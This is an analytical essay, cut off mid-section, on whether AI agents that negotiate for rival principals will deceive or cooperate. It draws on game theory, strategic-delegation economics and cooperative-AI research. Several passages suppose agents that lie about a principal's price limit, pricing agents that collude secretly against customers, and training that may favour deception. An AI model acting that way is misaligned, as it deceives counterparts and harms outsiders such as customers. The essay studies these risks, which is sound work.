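# Will AI agents that seek advantage deal with each other openly or adversarially?

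## The claim, its terms and the argument for it

An AI agent is an AI system that acts and communicates on someone's behalf with some autonomy. Its principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that groups of such agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. As agents spread, more of their dealings will be with counterparts, which are other agents whose principals want something different. According to one argument, these agents will come to hide information and to mislead and exploit one another, even if nobody who builds or uses them means any harm.

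A small purchase illustrates most of the problem. A woman sends an agent to negotiate for a second-hand piano. She hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000, and the agent knows both figures. The seller would take anything above $400. The seller's agent asks what her budget is. If the buyer's agent reveals her $1,000 limit, the seller's agent has good reason to ask for something close to it. The buyer's agent could also decline to answer, or say that she hopes to pay $500, which is true but leaves out her limit. Or it could lie and say that $500 is the most she can pay. The answer may determine who gets most of the $600 between the buyer's limit and the seller's.

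An agent can do all of this without being malicious. A non-malicious agent pursues its principal's goal and places no value on harming the counterpart. The agent that lies about the $1,000 fits that description, because a price of $500 would suit it just as well even if the seller were delighted with the sale.

### Mixed motives and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The piano's buyer and seller both prefer any price between $400 and $1,000 to no sale, but they disagree about which price. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive interaction, one in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that pure conflict is rare by comparison. It cites a catalogue of the simplest games, in which two players each choose between two actions. Ranking the outcomes from best to worst for each player gives 144 distinct games,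 and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common.

The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects, and the first number in each cell is the agent's payoff:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the counterpart cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the counterpart defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The agent therefore does better by defecting either way. The same is true for the counterpart, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have cooperated and got 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

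*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes two incentives to defect in such games. Greed is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, here 5 − 3 = 2. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector, here 1 − 0 = 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, so even an agent that is certain its counterpart will cooperate earns more by defecting. Stag Hunt has fear but no greed, so trust is enough for two players to cooperate.

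The piano sale is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each agent chooses between disclosing its principal's limit and hiding it, and if the outcomes rank in the order that game requires. If both agents disclosed, they would quickly agree on the midpoint, $700. If only one disclosed, it would give up most of the $600 to the other. If both hid their limits, they would haggle and sometimes lose a sale that both principals wanted. The outcomes may not rank that way in real bargaining, and much of the argument depends on whether they do.

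Things can go badly even when interests diverge only slightly. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the lower number sets the overall quality. An agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower number, or 2 if the numbers are equal. When both pick 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, its counterpart then does better by picking 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is 0 and 0, with a payoff of 2 each. A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that a longer scale can bring the agents as close as one likes to perfect agreement with the people they serve, and the bad equilibrium still remains.

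### Two questions and three kinds of openness

Whether AI agents cooperate or compete is a separate question from whether they do so openly or in secret, and all four combinations occur. People often treat the two as one scale when they ask whether agents will be "adversarial or transparent".

| | Openly | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | Two firms' delivery agents share their schedules and fill one lorry instead of two | Two shops' pricing agents keep prices high together and hide it from customers |
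| **Compete** | Two agents bid against each other in an auction where everyone sees the bids | The buyer's agent tells the seller's agent that $500 is her absolute limit |

The shops' agents are colluding, which means they cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Knowing only that agents cooperated would therefore give us little basis for judging whether the result was good. The bidders in the auction, meanwhile, may compete hard without lying. Adversarial behaviour here means gaining at the counterpart's expense by deception, manipulation, threats or exploitation, so it excludes hard but honest competition. Silence is harder to classify, because an agent that refuses to discuss its principal's limit is keeping a secret but deceiving nobody.

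An agent can also be open about any one of three things without being open about the others. It can be open about who it is, which includes being a machine and representing a particular person or firm. It can be open about what it knows, such as the buyer's $1,000 limit. And it can be open about how it decides, by showing its instructions or its code. The buyer's agent might truthfully identify itself and its principal but still keep the limit secret. Openness about one thing may also reveal another, since a seller's agent that could read the buyer's instructions would find the limit written there.

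A lasting identity lets counterparts keep a record of an agent's past conduct. A disclosed fact helps with the current deal if the counterpart can check it. Seeing the agent's decision procedure lets a counterpart predict what it will do, including in new situations. An agent behaves transparently when it gives the counterpart accurate access to at least one of these, and a claim that agents are transparent is incomplete unless it specifies which.

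### The argument in four premises

The pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Principals want agents that win them strategic advantage, that is, a better outcome that comes from influencing what the counterpart believes or does.
2. Hiding or misstating information often brings such an advantage.
3. Agents cannot get, on credible terms, the openness that would make cooperation safe.
4. Competition removes agents that forgo the advantage.

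Therefore agents that represent different principals will converge on adversarial behaviour.

Hammond and colleagues observe that the selfish incentives behind a conflict also give each side a reason to adopt AI, to get ahead of the other. In their example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user means the restaurants no harm, but the assistant makes it easy to shift a cost onto them. Still, principals also pay for lawsuits, lost customers and failed deals. They want advantage net of those costs, and an agent that lies constantly may not deliver it.

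The premise about information rests on older economics. In an example made famous by the economist George Akerlof, the seller of a used car knows its condition and the buyer does not, so the buyer discounts whatever the seller says, and a good car may go unsold. Hammond and colleagues draw from this the general point that information is a strategic asset which any selfish actor has reason to protect. Dafoe and colleagues treat the incentive to deceive, and the resulting risk of being deceived, as the basic obstacle to communication under mixed motives. But the owner of a good car would gladly reveal everything, and loses the sale for lack of a way to be believed. Secrecy is a disadvantage to that owner, so the premise needs the word "often" to allow for such cases.

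The argument's premise about credibility is the one most vulnerable to new technology. Engineers could make it false, but they could not do the same to the premise about what principals want. The buyer's agent could safely disclose $1,000 if it knew that the seller's agent would disclose $400 and that both would then split the difference, but whichever agent discloses first has no such assurance. Disclosing decision procedures raises the same doubt, because a principal can claim to run one program while running another. Theorists have shown that agents able to read each other's code can reach cooperative outcomes they could not reach otherwise. As of February 2025, however, this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications, according to Hammond and colleagues.

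The last premise is that developers and users select among agents, keeping those that perform well and dropping the rest. Hammond and colleagues consider it plausible that training systems against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss, would favour traits such as deception and aggression, much as evolution may have favoured them in people. But selection favours whatever behaviour earns the most across all of an agent's dealings, so if counterparts learn to avoid agents that lie, developers and users will drop those agents.

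The four premises, if accepted, lead fairly directly to agents that guard information, but not to agents that lie, threaten or manipulate. An agent that says "I don't discuss my client's limit" keeps much of the advantage that a lie would bring and runs less risk. That further conclusion therefore requires separate evidence that lies, threats or manipulation bring more advantage than silence, after allowing for the chance of exposure.

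### What "converge" would have to mean

As it stands, the conclusion is too loose to test. A single experiment in which some agents lie, or some are honest, does not establish convergence, because convergence is a change over time. Agents that start out different, because different companies trained them or different principals instructed them, would have to become more alike in how often they deceive or exploit counterparts, and the rate they reach would have to be high. This would have to happen without anyone telling them to deceive, and under conditions stated in advance: what is at stake, whether the parties will meet again, and what each can check about the other.

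Evidence against the claim, put that way, would include honest agents holding their share of the market, differences between developers' agents persisting through many rounds of competition, and rates of deception falling as agents become more capable.

Agents might also all converge on the same conditional policy of being open with counterparts they can verify and guarded with everyone else. Observers would then see the same agents deal honestly in one market and deceive in another, which would look like disagreement even though they all follow the same policy. So a test has to vary the conditions as well as watch the agents.

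### Where the argument comes from

The parts of the four premises come largely from three works on cooperation among AI systems. Dafoe and colleagues, writing from DeepMind, Oxford and Waterloo, complained that AI research had paid too much attention to games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, which leave no room for cooperation because one side's gain is the other's loss. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15 percent of the citations to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics papers. Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished the "vertical" problem of getting an agent to do what its principal wants from the "horizontal" problem between principals who want different things. Solving the vertical problem makes each agent more faithful to its principal, but it does not solve the horizontal one.

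Clifton added reasons to think AI changes the old problem. Capable systems may be better able to make binding commitments, to modify themselves or build successors, and to model one another. The losses from a failed bargain also grow with the power of the parties. He took three explanations from the political scientist James Fearon for why rational parties fight even though fighting is wasteful: they cannot commit to a settlement, they have private information and reason to misrepresent it, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. The first two reappear in the argument's premises about credibility and information.

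Hammond and colleagues supply the taxonomy that many later discussions of such failures can use. They distinguish three:

- miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together;
- conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate;
- collusion, in which agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as in markets.

Deception appears among the taxonomy's causes, under information asymmetries, rather than on its list of failures. The definition of conflict shows why this distinction is useful. Conflict is any mixed-motive outcome that leaves room to make one party better off without making another worse off. Suppose the buyer's agent lies about her limit and the sale falls through. That is conflict, since both principals have lost something they could have had. If the lie works and the piano sells for $500, there is no conflict, because the lie has only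 moved money from the seller to the buyer. An agent could therefore behave adversarially repeatedly without causing what the taxonomy counts as conflict.

### The opposing view

The opposing argument is that mutual defection is wasteful, because each agent gets 1 when both could have had 3. Agents that can work this out will look for a way to avoid it, and their principals have good reason to want them to find one. Software agents also have ways to avoid it that people mostly lack.

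Better communication alone does not produce cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma because, as Dafoe and colleagues stress, the players already know everything relevant. An agent can change the outcome if it can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other then chooses between a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so it cooperates. People seldom manage such commitments without courts and contracts. Dafoe and colleagues expect cryptography, tamper-resistant hardware and self-executing contracts to make them available to machines, in some cases with no central authority to enforce them. For cases where one large commitment is too risky, Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a gradual version modelled on disarmament, in which each side gives up options a step at a time and verifies the other's step before taking its next. Programs suit this approach because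 two developers can take turns committing lines of code that rule out particular strategies.

AI systems may also be better than people at keeping secrets. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing the buyer's limit after learning it, whereas a person cannot reliably forget it. The buyer would then have one less reason to hide the limit.

Even when two sides want something that can't be divided, both can do better than fighting. Clifton imagines two countries that claim the same territory. Suppose it is worth 100 to each, the stronger country would win a war 60 percent of the time, and war would do 20 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the stronger country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the weaker. If both trust the same simulator, they can let it draw the winner with the same odds, which is worth 60 to the stronger country and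 40 to the weaker. Neither has reason to prefer war, as long as they agree on the odds and the loser honours the draw.

Those two provisos reintroduce the problems of private information and commitment, where the opposing view is weakest. Hammond and colleagues trace bargaining failures to the parties' incentives, so they do not expect general progress in AI to remove them by default. Devices that make promises credible also make threats credible. Clifton warns that each side may race to commit to an aggressive demand before the other can, like two drivers on a collision course who both throw out their steering wheels.

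Verification also has limits. A cryptographic protocol might prove to the seller's agent that the buyer's agent has instructions to pay no more than $600. But the buyer wrote those instructions, and she could have written $600 even if she would pay $1,000.

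## Why firms may give their agents aggressive aims

The argument's first premise is that principals want agents that win them strategic advantage. Economists found in the 1980s that a firm can sometimes earn more by giving its agent an aim other than maximising profit, because rivals respond differently to such an agent. Giving an agent different aims from one's own for this reason is called strategic delegation.

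The idea goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on bargaining. John Vickers applied it to competing firms in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when every firm uses it. The agents in their model are human managers. Two owners, who care only about profit, each choose how their manager's pay depends on profit and sales revenue. The managers then learn each other's contracts and compete.

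### Two firms that choose how much to produce

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit. Each decides how much to produce, and the price in dollars is 100 minus their combined output. A neutral agent, which aims only to maximise its firm's profit, does best by subtracting the rival's output from 90 and producing half of what remains. Two neutral agents therefore settle on 30 units each. The price is $40, so each firm makes $30 on each unit and $900 in total.

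Now one owner tells its agent to act as if each unit cost −$8, which means maximising sales revenue plus a bonus of $8 per unit sold and ignoring the real cost. The agent now subtracts the rival's output from 108 instead of 90 before halving. The rival's agent is still neutral, but it cuts back because it knows the aggressive agent will produce a lot. They settle on 42 units for the aggressive agent and 24 for the neutral one, at a price of $34. Each unit still costs $10 to make, so the aggressive agent's firm earns 42 × $24 = $1,008 and its rival earns 24 × $24 = $576.

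A neutral agent could not get the same result by announcing that it would produce 42 units. If the rival did cut back to 24, the neutral agent would earn its firm more, $1,089, by producing only 33. The rival's agent can work this out, so it would not believe the announcement. The aggressive agent would still produce 42, because that is the best choice given the aim its owner has set.

The rival's owner can issue the same instruction. Both agents then produce 36 units, the price falls to $28, and each firm earns 36 × $18 = $648. The first number in each cell is the first firm's profit in dollars:

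| | Second firm's agent is neutral | Second firm's agent is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm's agent is neutral** | 900, 900 | 576, 1,008 |
| **First firm's agent is aggressive** | 1,008, 576 | 648, 648 |

The owners face a Prisoner's Dilemma when they design their agents. An aggressive agent earns its owner $108 more than a neutral one if the other agent is neutral and $72 more if the other is aggressive, yet both owners would prefer two neutral agents to two aggressive ones. The −$8 comes from Fershtman and Judd's formulas, and it is the only instruction that neither owner would want to change if both had issued it. Against a neutral rival, an owner would choose a more aggressive instruction, −$12.50, and earn $1,012.50.

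Customers benefit because the price falls from $40 to $28, and they buy 72 units instead of 60. The gap between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay grows by $792, while the two firms together lose $504. The aggressive agent competes hard, but no one lies or makes threats, so its behaviour is not adversarial as defined here. It still brings strategic advantage in the full sense, because the owner's extra $108 comes entirely from the rival's decision to produce less.

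The effect is strongest when there are only a few competing firms. A monopolist wants a neutral agent because it has no rival to influence. With ten firms in the market above, each firm in equilibrium tells its agent to act as if a unit cost about $2. With a hundred firms, that figure rises to about $9.10, which is close to the true cost.

An owner could also defend itself by ordering its agent to produce exactly 30 units whatever happens, because a rival gains nothing by being aggressive towards an agent that will not back down. Fershtman and Judd concede that if owners knew the state of the market in advance, they would probably both do this and earn $900 each. But owners hire agents partly to respond to conditions the owners cannot foresee, and an agent that is free to adjust its output to the market is also free to back down when a rival is aggressive.

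### Firms that set prices

The result reverses when firms set prices for products that are similar but not identical, such as two brands of running shoe. A firm usually does best to produce less when its rival produces more, but to raise its price when its rival does. So when firms compete on price, an owner gains from having an agent that rivals expect to charge a lot.

For example, suppose that each firm sells 43 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price and plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's price. A unit again costs $10. Two neutral agents charge $21 and earn $242 each. If both owners tell their agents to act as if a unit cost $11.50, the agents charge $22 and earn $252 each. An owner who does this alone still gains about $1, and the rival gains about $9 without changing its own agent's instructions. So the owners face no dilemma, and their extra profit comes from customers,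 who pay higher prices.

Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation moves the market towards perfect competition when firms choose quantities and towards collusion when they choose prices. A principal seeking strategic advantage therefore wants whichever agent will lead its rivals to respond in ways that help it, which may not be an aggressive one. Fershtman and Judd give advertising as another case. If more advertising by one firm leads others to advertise less, its owner has reason to reward advertising beyond what profit alone would justify.

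An owner could also influence a rival without giving its agent an aggressive aim. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), each firm's algorithm adjusts its price in whatever direction raises that firm's profit. The firms choose in advance how fast their algorithms adjust, and that choice affects the path the rival's price takes.

### Whether rivals can see the instructions

In the quantity example, the rival's agent cut back because it knew its opponent was aggressive. Suppose the firm keeps its aggressive instruction secret, and the rival's agent, expecting a neutral opponent, produces 30 units. The aggressive agent then produces 39, the price falls to $31, and its firm earns $819, which is $81 less than it would have earned with a neutral agent. If nobody else can see or infer an owner's instructions, the owner does best by telling its agent to maximise profit.

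Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved more generally that hidden contracts leave a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes exactly as they would be if the principals played for themselves, provided two conditions hold. Principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone must know there is a contract that solves the ordinary problems of getting an agent to do its job. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. For example, a firm might pay its sales staff on commission merely to make them work hard, but the commission would also commit them to selling aggressively.

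A firm may sometimes gain from giving its agent aggressive aims even if the other side can see only that the agent exists, not what its aims are. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) considers a proposer who can make one of two offers. The low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and the high offer reverses these amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person accepts the low offer, because $1 is better than nothing. But the responder could hire an agent who gets paid only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. The proposer cannot see this contract, but may reason that nobody would pay for an agent who was going to accept $1 anyway, and so make the high offer.

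The proposer might also believe that the agent is a pushover and make the low offer, and that belief can support an equilibrium too. Koçkesen and Ok rule out this equilibrium by arguing that hiring someone takes time and money, so people rarely do it by mistake. The inference would be weaker for AI agents, because when almost everyone uses one and it costs very little, the counterpart can infer hardly anything about an agent's instructions from its presence.

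Rivals can also learn an agent's aims from its actions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied a software version of the quantity game in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*. Each firm reports its cost to a learning algorithm, which then plays many rounds for the firm. The algorithms minimise regret, which means that over time each does about as well as if it had always played the single action that turned out best. They are not designed to reward or punish each other.

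In one example, the true unit cost is 0.50 and the price is 1 minus total output. A firm that tells its own algorithm that the cost is 0.375 raises its profit by an eighth, provided its rival reports honestly. When both firms can misreport, they settle on a reported cost of 0.40, and each earns 28 percent less profit than if both had been honest. The rival's algorithm learns to produce less because it observes higher output round after round, so in a long interaction an owner can gain from a false report even if it stays secret.

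But misreporting does not always hurt the users as a group. Kolumbus and Nisan also describe a game in which one player has an action that is best whatever the other does. If both users misreport, both can end up better off than if they had been honest. In games like matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, either user can gain by misreporting if the other is honest, but in equilibrium both get what they would have got by being honest.

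A principal has no reason to mislead a loyal agent if the other side has no chance to react. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) considers agents that each turn their principal's report into a message to a fixed mechanism, such as an auction. The most a principal can gain by misreporting equals the agent's regret, which here means how far the agent's result falls short of the best one it could have reached for the principal. The regret is zero if the agent already does the best it can.

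Openness about agents' instructions can support cooperation as well as aggression. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the agents' contracts, delegation can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the only equilibrium of this kind of game. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the quantity example, one such outcome is for each firm to produce 22.5 units and earn $1,012.50. Each firm earns only $648 if the owners' instructions just mix profit with sales, but other kinds of contract can do better for them. For instance, an agent that gets a reward for reaching a profit of $1,012.50, and nothing extra for exceeding it, has no reason to overproduce after reaching that target. This cooperation would be expensive for customers, who would pay $55 a unit.

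The aggressive owner in the quantity example wants its instruction to be public, and loses money if nobody believes it. Fershtman and Judd likewise conclude that each owner will want its manager's incentives to be common knowledge. This complicates the pessimistic argument, whose premises about information and credibility suggest that agents hide how they decide because openness would weaken them. An agent whose instructions rivals can read may instead be openly aggressive.

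### Agent design as a game

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, a paper that calls for outside mediation of agent design, treat a principal's choice of AI agent as a move in a game. Each principal picks an agent from the set available to it, and this choice covers the underlying model, the prompt and any tools as well as the agent's aims. The agents then interact, but the interaction matters only through each principal's payoff, which is what the principal can expect from the interaction minus the cost of its agent.

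In their main example, two parties use agents to bargain over a contract. Each can choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Player 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. In each cell, player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 1: strong model | Player 1: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: strong model** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2: cheap model** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
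| **Player 2: strong model and tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2: cheap model and tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 does better with the cheap model whatever player 2 chooses, and player 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each therefore gets 3.90, but they would have got 3.91 and 4.23 with two strong models and no tool.

The tool causes most of the loss. When both players use cheap models, it adds 0.24 to the value of the deal but costs 0.91 to run. Player 2 buys it because it also shifts the division of the deal in player 2's favour. As a result, player 2 gains 0.05 and player 1 loses 0.72.

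Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator, such as the platform on which the agents meet, change the game. The simplest way is to ban a design. Without the tool, the players get 4.62 and 3.85, and their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The mediator could also tax or subsidise designs, recommend a combination of designs that no player would want to depart from alone, or decide what information to give the players before they choose.

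The mediator can change what principals choose by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two principals must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' negotiations. If both choose language, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises the first principal a bonus of 6 if it chooses language while the second chooses the structured format. Language is then the better choice for the first principal whatever the second does. The second knows this and chooses language too, so the mediator doesn't pay the bonus.

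The bargaining example shows that a bad equilibrium is possible, but it is little evidence of how common such cases are, because Madmon and Tennenholtz picked the numbers by hand to produce one. Player 1 would gain only 0.01 from the outcome that both players prefer. The ban also leaves player 2 slightly worse off, with 3.85 instead of 3.90, so player 2 has reason to oppose it. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation may benefit some at the expense of others, and that many open-source and decentralised systems have nobody who can impose it.

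A larger difficulty is deciding whose welfare counts. Madmon and Tennenholtz measure social welfare by adding up the players' payoffs. By that standard, a mediator in the quantity example should ban aggressive agents, because the firms would together earn $504 more. But customers would lose $792. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including affected outsiders as players in the model, which would reverse the recommendation in this example.

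### From managers' contracts to prompts

Strategic delegation should be easier with AI agents than with managers in one respect. An owner can rarely find a manager with exactly the preferences it wants, or create those preferences with a contract. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that developers and users can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly. In their "preference selection game", people first choose their agents' aims, and then the agents bargain. Because people often gain from an agent that is less desperate for a deal, they warn of a race to the bottom in which everyone's agents are too stubborn to agree.

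In the piano sale, for instance, the seller could tell her agent to refuse anything below $800. The buyer would go up to $1,000, so if her agent believes this, it will pay at least $800. But if the buyer has told her own agent to refuse anything above $600, there is no sale, and they lose the $600 they could have shared. For the two producers, an aggressive agent was the best answer to an aggressive rival, whereas a buyer facing a stubborn seller would do better to give in. The danger is the race to commit that Clifton described.

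Prompts are also harder for others to observe than the contracts in these models, and easier to change. Developers generally hide their system prompts, as Hadfield and Koh note. Fershtman and Judd assumed that managers' contracts change rarely, and Koçkesen and Ok's result holds only if renegotiation is costly or limited. A user can rewrite a prompt between two messages. The seller's agent may truthfully report that it has orders to refuse less than $800, but the buyer's agent cannot check this or know whether the orders will be the same in five minutes. A prompt is therefore a weak commitment in a single negotiation. It should work better where agents meet repeatedly, as pricing algorithms do, because rivals can respond to what they observe.

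Aims that come from training may be more credible than aims set in a prompt, because retraining a model takes longer than editing a prompt, and anyone with access to the model can test how it bargains. A firm that uses a model known for walking away from poor offers might benefit from that reputation. But if the developer sells the same model to everyone, the firm's rivals can get the same benefit, so the firm would need its own version to have an advantage over them.

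All of this assumes that an agent pursues the aim its principal gives it. Hadfield and Koh doubt that this is a safe assumption, citing research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences that users can steer. Even an agent without an aggressive aim may not behave as the textbook predicts. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models, including the now outdated GPT-4, choose quantities in simulated markets. The models responded well to opponents that followed textbook strategies, but when they played one another they produced less than the Nash equilibrium quantity. An owner who told such an agent to act as if a unit cost −$8 could not be sure how much it would produce, or how far the rival's agent would back down.

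## When an agent gains by revealing or hiding what it knows

An agent usually knows facts about its principal's position, such as what a buyer would pay, what a product costs to make, or whether a car has a fault. The pessimistic argument rests on the premise that hiding or misstating such facts often brings an advantage. Economists have found conditions in which it does, and others in which whoever holds the fact is eager to reveal it.

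### Bargaining when each side knows only its own limit

In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a sale in which the buyer and seller make sealed offers at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose the item's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and each side knows only its own figure.

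A buyer who values the item at $60 has reason to offer less. If sellers always asked for exactly their cost, an offer of $60 would earn the buyer $9 on average, and an offer of $40 would earn $12. With the lower offer, the buyer misses the sale when the cost is between $40 and $60, but pays less whenever the cost is below $40. Sellers have the same reason to ask for more than their cost.

In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of the value plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two thirds of the cost plus $25. The buyer who values the item at $60 offers $48.33. A seller with a cost of $45 asks for $55, so they do not trade, although a sale would have gained them $15 in total. A sale goes through only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. This prevents 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, but those are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get about 84 percent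 of the possible gains.

The table shows each side's average gain per meeting, in dollars, across all values and costs, with the buyer's gain first. "Shades" means making the equilibrium offer, except that buyers and sellers who could never trade at that offer state their true value or cost.

| | Seller asks for its cost | Seller shades |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer offers full value** | 8.33, 8.33 | 5.21, 10.68 |
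| **Buyer shades** | 10.68, 5.21 | 7.03, 7.03 |

For principals whose agents make many such deals, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which shading counts as defecting. Hiding the limit in the piano sale might count as defecting too. But nobody in this game has lied, because a buyer who offers $48.33 isn't claiming anything about what the item is worth to them.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that better rules cannot remove the problem. When the buyer's possible values and the seller's possible costs overlap, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale if both sides take part voluntarily, each does best by reporting its value or cost truthfully, and no outsider pays a subsidy. In this example, any such procedure can achieve at most 84 percent of the possible gains, however clever the agents are.

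Private information may delay deals between language models more than it prevents them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models negotiate supply contracts in which only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gains, before any penalty for delay. However, they needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Under the assumed penalties for delay, they lost 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains by taking longer.

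### Why the best sellers disclose

An agent may have no incentive to hide a fact that it can prove. Suppose five sellers have goods of quality 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect. If no seller proves anything, buyers pay $60, the average. The sellers with quality 80 and 100 can then get a higher price by showing an inspection report.

Once they do, buyers know that a silent seller has quality 60 at most, and they pay silent sellers only $40. The seller with quality 60 now gains by disclosing, which lowers the price for silent sellers to $30. The seller with quality 40 then gains by disclosing too. Only the seller with quality 20 has nothing to gain, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence.

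Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. Sellers disclose to get a higher price, so the process doesn't depend on their honesty, and agents that care only about their principals' profit would disclose too. The owner of a good used car in Akerlof's example needs only a report that buyers trust.

Unravelling can also reveal the most a buyer will pay. A buyer with a low limit would like to prove it to get a lower price, so a seller might suspect that a silent buyer has a high limit.

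### Where unravelling fails

Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s that some sellers may prefer to keep quiet when proof costs money. If the cost is small, such as $5 in the example above, every seller except the worst still discloses. If it is $15, there are two possible outcomes. In one, the sellers with quality 20 and 40 both stay silent and get $30 each, because the better one would keep only $25 after paying for proof. In the other, buyers assume the worst about any silent seller, so silence brings only $20 and the seller with quality 40 pays for proof. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu show more generally that full disclosure is possible even when it costs money, contrary to a common claim in accounting research. They also argue for selecting the equilibrium in which silence brings the highest price, which in the $15 case is the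 one where two sellers stay silent.

Buyers may also doubt whether the seller has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Suppose that half of all sellers have no inspection report and cannot prove that they lack one. A silent seller might be hiding a bad report or might have none, so buyers pay about $51. A seller who knows its good has quality 40 will therefore keep quiet. An agent should be able to claim ignorance of some facts but not others. A buyer's agent can hardly claim not to know its principal's limit, because it needs the figure to decide which offers to accept, but a seller's agent may well never have seen a car's repair history.

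Unravelling can also fail when the receiver of the information has only a few actions to choose from, as Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*. Suppose the price is fixed at $50 and buyers can only take it or leave it. If all five sellers stay silent, the expected quality is 60, so buyers accept. Good sellers then gain nothing by separating themselves from bad ones, and buyers will sometimes pay $50 for a good of quality 20.

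An agent also gains nothing by revealing a fact that lets its counterpart take the whole gain from the deal. Suppose that five buyers value an item at $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100, and that the seller, whose cost is zero, makes one final offer. The seller earns most by asking for $60, which leaves the $80 and $100 buyers with gains of $20 and $40. If either proved its value, the seller would charge that full amount. The $20 and $40 buyers could prove that $60 is too much for them, but the seller would then charge them their full value, leaving them no gain. The piano buyer likewise gains nothing by revealing its $1,000 limit if the seller's agent can make a final offer.

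A buyer's agent can reveal the most it will pay without stating it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that buyers who conceded quickly gave this limit away. The most successful sellers opened far above their cost and came down over several rounds, so different buyers paid different prices.

### Talk that nobody can check

When unravelling fails, it is usually because nobody can prove the fact. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed party can convey by words alone, which economists call cheap talk. Suppose an adviser knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer wants to estimate it correctly, but the adviser wants the estimate to be 12 points too high. If the buyer believed exact figures, an adviser who saw 50 would report 62, so the buyer can't trust exact figures.

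In equilibrium, the adviser can convey at most whether the quality is below or above 26. The buyer estimates 13 after hearing "low" and 63 after hearing "high", the middle of each range. An adviser who sees exactly 26 would like an estimate of 38, which is 25 points from both. Advisers who see less than 26 prefer to say "low", and those who see more prefer "high", so the buyer can believe the message.

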